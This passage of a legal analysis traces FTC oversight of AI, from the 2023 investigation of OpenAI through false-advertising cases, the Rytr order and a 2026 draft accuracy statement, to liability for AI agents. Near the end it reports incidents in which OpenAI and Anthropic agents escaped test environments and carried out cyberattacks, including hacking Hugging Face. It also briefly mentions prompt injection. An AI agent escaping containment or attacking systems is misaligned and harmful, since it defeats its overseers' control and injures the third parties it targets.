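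On privacy, the FTC asked how OpenAI had obtained its training data, whether by scraping websites or buying it, and what it did to remove personal information. ArentFox Schiff thought the agency might be considering a theory based on change of purpose. People share social media posts with other users of the site, and the FTC might argue that training a model on those posts is an unfair or deceptive use. Such a ruling would threaten the way most developers build their models. The FTC also asked about a March 2023 bug that let some ChatGPT users see titles from other people's chat histories, along with payment-related information, and about prompt injection, in which someone writes text that makes a model ignore its instructions.

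The FTC asked what OpenAI had done about the risk that its products would generate false or disparaging statements about real people, according to Insurance Journal (2023). It also asked for complaints about the "safety challenges" listed in the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's description of the model's risks. The challenges included invented facts, hate speech, disinformation, help with weapons or hacking, and users' overreliance on the model.

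Several questions resemble advice that Atleson had published by then:

| What the FTC asked about | Closest advice in Atleson's posts | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements and public claims about the products' abilities and accuracy | February: hold evidence for performance claims | Very close |
| Disclosures of limits and risks, and research into what consumers understand | February: a claim true only under certain conditions can mislead. May: people may trust chatbots too much | Fairly close |
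| Risk assessments and complaints about safety | February and March: assess foreseeable risks and take precautions before release | Very close |
| Oversight of outside companies that build on OpenAI's models | March: use safeguards that third parties cannot remove | Partial |
| False statements about real people | May: chatbots answer confidently even when the answer is fictional | Slight |
| Scraped data, privacy controls and the chat-history bug | None | None |

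Lawyers immediately saw the connection. ArentFox Schiff wrote that the FTC had previewed the advertising questions in its blog posts, and Frankfurt Kurnit linked them to the agency's earlier warnings about unsupported claims. But the posts may not have caused the questions. FTC lawyers investigating an advertiser ordinarily ask for its advertisements and the evidence behind them, so they would probably have asked OpenAI for both even without Atleson's posts. The posts did give companies like OpenAI a few months' notice of what the lawyers might ask.

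In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, filed a complaint asking the FTC to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases of GPT-4, then the company's newest model. SiliconANGLE (2023) mentioned the complaint when the demand became public. The FTC declined to comment on the investigation, so it is hard to know how much the complaint influenced it.

### Objections to the investigation

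Khan testified before the House Judiciary Committee the day the news broke. She told members that the FTC had heard reports of ChatGPT revealing people's sensitive information to strangers and producing libelous or flatly untrue statements. Dan Bishop, a Republican from North Carolina, asked what authority the agency had over such statements, since libel and defamation are usually matters of state law. Khan answered that the FTC focused on substantial injury to people rather than on defamation as such, and that the misuse of private information could also fall within its powers.

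Bishop had a point, because Section 5 was not written to settle defamation disputes. If a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant has a fraud conviction, and the employer rejects the applicant as a result, the applicant can sue for defamation. A court can then weigh the falsehood, the damage and how careful the chatbot's maker was. Deception law protects consumers, and the applicant may never have used the chatbot.

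The FTC still has two possible arguments. If OpenAI advertised its product as more accurate than it was, the employer is a misled customer, and this is an ordinary substantiation case. The unfairness test might also cover the applicant directly, since a lost job is a substantial injury that the applicant couldn't have avoided by being careful. But the FTC would have to persuade a court that someone who never used the product counts as a consumer, and show that OpenAI could have prevented such errors without making the product much less useful. The advertising argument is much safer and the closest to Atleson's February post.

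In September 2023, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a broader objection in a letter to Khan, which he said ChatGPT had helped draft. Cruz argued that the op-ed and the demand went beyond the powers Congress had given the FTC and threatened constitutionally protected speech. He said the agency had traditionally acted against harmful uses of products, not their design. He compared going after AI developers for what fraudsters do to regulating the design of cell phones to enforce the do-not-call list. He also objected to questions about "disinformation" and about users' attempts to get around ChatGPT's filters, and he asked who had leaked the demand. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the leak "does not help build trust".

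One of Cruz's questions related to Atleson through the 2022 report to Congress, which had discussed "inoculation theory", the idea that people resist false claims better if someone warns them in advance. Cruz asked whether the FTC would now judge OpenAI by whether it used such methods.

The letter's strongest argument is about speech. Congress has not banned disinformation in general, and a company that receives a long list of questions about it may start filtering lawful material to satisfy the agency. But the FTC had taken "disinformation" from OpenAI's own list of risks, and asking for complaints about a risk is not the same as punishing it. ArentFox Schiff thought the agency was partly trying to educate itself about a new technology and partly checking whether OpenAI's records matched its public statements. Checking records against public statements is ordinary deception work, but a CID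 is less suited to educating the agency, since the FTC can use Section 6(b) to study an industry.

Cruz was less careful about the legal threshold. He wrote that the FTC needs reason to believe a company has evidence of an unfair or deceptive practice before it can issue a CID. But he asked for proof that the agency had reason to believe OpenAI had violated Section 5, and that is the test for issuing a complaint. If the FTC had to meet that test before asking for documents, it could rarely investigate.

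### Whether the investigation had an outcome

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published a complaint, settlement or closing letter from its 2023 investigation of OpenAI. It may have closed the matter without announcing it, since it does not always publish closing letters. In 2025 the White House called for a review of investigations begun under Khan.

The agency has since opened another investigation of OpenAI. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, it confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had been examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers since that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents in which their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*,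 wrote that the investigation could signal a shift away from the government's mostly hands-off approach to AI.

The FTC sent new CIDs to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The 2023 demand covered the same four subjects, but the incidents are now much more serious than a leak of chat titles. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them.

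## Later cases and the change of FTC leadership

The 2023 investigation of OpenAI has led to no public case, but the FTC brought a series of smaller cases against companies that sold or used AI. Most concerned false advertising, and the agency kept bringing cases of that kind after Andrew Ferguson replaced Khan as chair in January 2025. It later abandoned the case that most closely matched Atleson's advice about tools for deception.

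### False claims about AI

In August 2023, six months after Atleson's post on exaggerated claims, the FTC sued the people behind Automators AI. They sold online stores on Amazon's and Walmart's websites and told buyers that AI would help make the stores profitable. The FTC alleged that most buyers never recovered what they had paid, that Amazon and Walmart regularly suspended the stores for breaking their rules, and that the losses came to about $22 million. The operators settled in 2024, surrendering assets and accepting a lifetime ban on selling business opportunities. Their false promises of income would have been illegal even if they had not mentioned AI.

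In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three involved more online-store schemes. The law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) that four of the five "would be unremarkable except for the connection to AI". One of those four was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and said its chatbot could produce valid legal documents. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested the chatbot against human lawyers, according to Ballard Spahr's *The FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions Against Certain Businesses*. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits, as Claims Journal's *FTC Announces Crackdown on Deceptive AI Claims, Schemes* (2024) reported.

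Atleson had told companies that they need proof before they claim AI does a job better than the alternative, and a claim to replace lawyers is such a comparison. Because sellers must have their evidence before they advertise, the FTC's lawyers could rely on DoNotPay's lack of testing without showing that its chatbot gave bad legal advice. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, supported the case.

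Atleson led the case against Evolv, which the FTC announced in November 2024. Evolv sold AI-powered scanners to schools and claimed that they would detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student, and had stopped pupils over laptops and binders. Raising a scanner's sensitivity catches more knives but also stops more pupils over harmless items, a tradeoff that Evolv had advertised schools could avoid. The settlement banned unsupported claims about the scanners and let some schools cancel their contracts, but Evolv paid nothing.

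In August 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC finalized a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC cited independent testing that found 53 percent accuracy on general text. The detector's model had been trained on academic writing, so the case illustrates Atleson's warning about claims that hold only under certain conditions. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims without evidence and notify its customers. The same month, the FTC sued Air AI over claims about how much buyers could earn with its conversational AI product and, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), how well the product handled customer service.

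The FTC had also acted on a risk that Atleson described in February 2023, when he told companies not to blame a vendor or a "black box" for foreseeable failures. In December 2023 it charged the pharmacy chain Rite Aid with unfairness over face recognition software meant to spot shoplifters. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, and that staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers after false matches. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for security. Deception would have been an awkward charge, because the shoppers had not relied on any claim about the software. But the FTC could point to people the software had already hurt, which it could not do in its case against Rytr.

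### The complaint against Rytr

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 templates for emails, blog posts, story plots and other text. One of them, "Testimonial & Review", drafted a customer review from a product name or a few keywords and a choice of tone. For $29 a month, a subscriber could generate unlimited reviews. The complaint alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts and 114 had each generated more than 1,000, according to Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*.

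The FTC brought two charges against Rytr in September 2024. Under the means and instrumentalities theory, it alleged that the service's review drafts contained specific details the user had never supplied, so anyone who posted one unchanged would almost certainly mislead readers. It also called the service unfair because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews and had little or no legitimate use. It argued that readers could not protect themselves because they could not tell a fake review from a real one. Rytr settled and agreed never to sell a service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. The FTC approved the final order in December by three votes to two.

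The case fitted Atleson's March 2023 post, which had named fake consumer reviews as one of the things fraudsters could make with chatbots. But the complaint did not identify any published review that came from Rytr. Ferguson wrote that the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and Microsoft Word, since people can use any of these products to write a false review. He might have supported the case if Rytr's tool had no honest use, but he thought it plainly had one. A customer could ask for a first draft, correct the details and post an accurate review.

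Ferguson borrowed part of his argument from copyright law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that Sony could sell Betamax video recorders even though some buyers would copy programs illegally, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. The Court later held file-sharing companies responsible because they had distributed their software to promote infringement. Ferguson also relied on a 1963 appeals court decision under Section 5 against Waltham Watch, which had licensed its trademark to a clock seller, knew the seller was using it to deceive people, and did nothing.

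His most awkward example for the majority came from the FTC's own rulemaking. The Commission had proposed to ban supplying the means to impersonate a business or government agency. After commenters warned that the rule would punish suppliers who knew nothing about the fraud, the Commission removed the provision and, in early 2024, proposed a narrower one that covered only suppliers who knew or had reason to know of the fraud. A few months later the majority accused Rytr without alleging that it knew its customers were deceiving anyone.

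Melissa Holyoak, the other dissenter, concentrated on the unfairness charge. She pointed out that the complaint gave no time period for most of the drafts, so a subscriber who generated more than 100 might have done so over several years. She also thought the majority had ignored the tool's benefits. For example, an invented detail in a draft about dog shampoo might prompt a customer to remember that the dog had in fact started shedding more, and to warn other buyers. She objected to the scope of the order, which banned honest review-writing along with fraud.

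Holyoak also argued more broadly that companies often settle to avoid the cost of litigation, which lets the FTC advance a theory that a court would probably reject. Other companies may then change their products to comply with that theory. TechFreedom made a similar objection to Atleson's posts, but a settlement is harder to dismiss than a blog post because commissioners have voted for it.

The dissenters were right that the complaint was weak, although their comparison with pencils is too generous to Rytr, because a pencil does not invent a customer's experience with a shampoo. Someone who generates 10,000 reviews is very unlikely to be describing their own purchases. If the FTC had shown that Rytr noticed such accounts and kept serving them, it might have met Ferguson's own test of knowledge. Limiting the number of reviews per subscriber would also have dealt with the worst use of the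 tool without banning honest use.

### Ferguson's review of Khan's work

In March 2025, two months after Ferguson became chair, WIRED reported that the FTC had removed more than 300 business posts from its website, including *The Luring Test*. The removal did not change companies' legal duties, because staff guidance had never created any. But it made the FTC's advice harder to find, and companies could reasonably wonder whether the new leadership disagreed with it.

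The FTC restored at least some of the posts. Its blog listing included the March 2023 post on deepfakes in August 2025 and posts from early 2024 in June 2026. A stored copy of the FTC's page for *The Luring Test* carries two dates, May 2024 and November 2025. If the later date is right, the agency had restored that post by then, but it may not still be online.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration and to reconsider any existing orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Rytr order was the first cancelled under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The Commission, which by then consisted of Ferguson and Mark Meador, cancelled it on 22 December 2025 with Rytr's consent.

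In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners largely adopted the dissents. They described three situations in which a supplier can be liable for someone else's deception:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material to pass on to consumers.
- Its product is inherently deceptive, which cannot be true of a product with a legitimate use that benefits consumers.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

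The Rytr decision puts in doubt one sentence of Atleson's March 2023 post, which applied the FTC Act to a tool "effectively designed to deceive", "even if that's not its intended or sole purpose". Under the decision, a developer whose tool also has an honest purpose is generally not liable unless it knows or should know that a customer is using the tool to deceive people. Atleson's sentence still holds for a company that itself uses the tool to deceive people, and for a developer whose tool has no other use.

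The decision also weakens the legal case for the precautions Atleson recommended. A developer that never checks how customers use its product is less likely to learn about fraud, so it may be harder to sue than one that monitors carefully. The phrase "reason to know" limits this problem, but the commissioners did not explain how obvious the misuse has to be. No court has reviewed either version of the theory in a case about an AI writing tool, so a later Commission could return to the old one.

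The commissioners did not extend this leniency to companies that lie about their own products. They cited DoNotPay as an example of the cases they would continue to bring, and the actions against Workado and Air AI are consistent with that position.

### The 2026 draft statement on AI accuracy

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The commissioners responded in July 2026 with a nine-page draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It concerns steering, in which a company designs its system to pursue an objective other than the one its users expect.

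The argument applies the 1983 deception test. AI companies advertise their products as accurate, and the commissioners cited Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples. Consumers have come to trust these products with questions about health, money and relationships. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* quotes the draft's figure that people accept answers without further checking more than 90 percent of the time. If a company secretly makes its system put another objective ahead of accuracy, its silence is likely to mislead consumers about something that matters.

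The commissioners were concerned with deliberate choices rather than ordinary mistakes. One example is training a model to correct what its developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts. According to PPC Land, a company can still do this if it clearly discloses the choice. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and the disclosure must be more prominent the further the system departs from what users expect.

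The reasoning is close to that of *The Luring Test*. Atleson also argued that people trust chatbots more than they should and that companies should disclose hidden influences on the answers. His main example was a commercial relationship, which the draft's wording seems to cover too. For example, a budgeting chatbot that recommends an expensive lender because the lender pays for referrals is pursuing an objective its user does not expect.

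But a payment is much easier to prove than an ideological distortion. The FTC's lawyers can find a referral fee in a company's accounts and calculate the extra interest the borrower paid. To prove that a model's answer about history or discrimination is distorted, they would first have to establish what the undistorted answer is. Atleson was also willing to pursue companies that steered people into harmful decisions "deliberately or not", whereas the draft is limited to deliberate steering.

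The FTC has nearly reversed its position on discrimination. In April 2023, Khan and three other officials warned that automated tools with discriminatory effects could break the law. The 2026 draft instead warns companies that try to prevent such effects. Its main target is Colorado's AI law, which the state rewrote in May 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027. The commissioners argued that a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" could push a developer to distort accurate outputs to make results look more equal between groups. They added that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, although the FTC Act has no provision to that effect.

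Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants and adjusts the scores so that men and women pass at similar rates. If the developer advertises the rankings as purely accurate and hides the adjustment, the commissioners would consider that deceptive. But the developer could comply with both federal and Colorado law by telling employers about the adjustment. The draft's disclosure option therefore makes it hard to argue that Colorado's law forces anyone to deceive consumers.

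The adjustment might also make the software more accurate. If the developer trained it on records from a company that had overlooked capable women, the original scores would be wrong about them. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, raised a similar objection in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, accusing the FTC of falsely treating all efforts to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy.

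The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future in asking the FTC to withdraw the draft. The three groups argued in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the government may not decide which opinions in a chatbot's answers are accurate enough. They compared the draft to a policy telling newspapers either to change their editorial judgment or to print a prominent disclaimer about their ideology. They also said developers cannot avoid value judgments, because a model is not useful until its developers choose which answers it should prefer.

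The groups approved of the FTC's ordinary AI cases against DoNotPay, Evolv, Workado and Air AI because each concerned a claim about what a product could do. They wrote that the remedy for a false claim is to stop making it, whereas the draft would have a company redesign its product to match the FTC's reading of the advertisement. They preferred factual disclosures, such as publishing the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot).

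Their best criticism is that the commissioners cited no survey showing that consumers expect every AI system to put accuracy first, even though the FTC requires companies to substantiate their own claims. The advertisements the commissioners did cite make different promises. xAI sells Grok as "truth-seeking" and unfiltered, while Anthropic describes Claude as safe as well as accurate, so a customer who reads both has some reason to expect different priorities. A case against one company over a specific promise would be much stronger than a general rule about all of them.

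The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, shared the FTC's worry about state laws but opposed the draft. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer warned that companies can't build fifty versions of the same model, and that the strictest state may end up setting the rules for everyone. They wanted Congress to solve this with a national law, and the FTC to address state interference with commerce without "algorithmic speech policing".

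The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August 2026, a month after the comment period closed. Even a final version would only explain how the commissioners interpret Section 5, and they would still have to persuade a court when they brought a case.

### Responsibility for AI agents

By the autumn of 2026 the FTC was more worried about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In one of the incidents under investigation, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. At a Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson said companies are responsible for what their agents do. He compared an agent to any other tool that follows an instruction, according to Zweifel-Keegan, and said nobody would respond by asking "what do we do about the tool?" He wanted to rely on existing consumer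 protection and product liability law and consider new powers only if those laws proved insufficient.

Ferguson also criticized companies for describing agents as if they were people, which he saw as a way to avoid blame. The judges who gave Atleson his award had praised him for avoiding the same habit. Atleson's warning about the "black box" defense applies even more directly to a company that says its agent acted on its own.

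Companies may need better records to defend themselves. Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan concluded that firms will in practice have to log who authorized each task, what the agent was allowed to do and what limits applied. The advice is sensible, but it is one commentator's inference from a speech, and the Commission has not voted on any such requirement.

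Section 5 could be useful here because the FTC does not have to prove intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee the week after Ferguson spoke that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. The main federal statute covers a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer, and a company may not have intended its agent to do so. The FTC could instead argue that the company failed to control its agent and caused consumers an injury they couldn't avoid.

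This is compatible with the Rytr decision as long as the company that built the agent also runs it, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident. It is harder to apply when a customer runs the agent. Suppose a small business tells a sales agent built by another company to find new clients, and the agent invents testimonials without being told to. Ferguson's comparison with a tool suggests that the business is responsible, and under the Rytr decision the developer would probably be liable only if it knew or had reason to know what the agent was doing.
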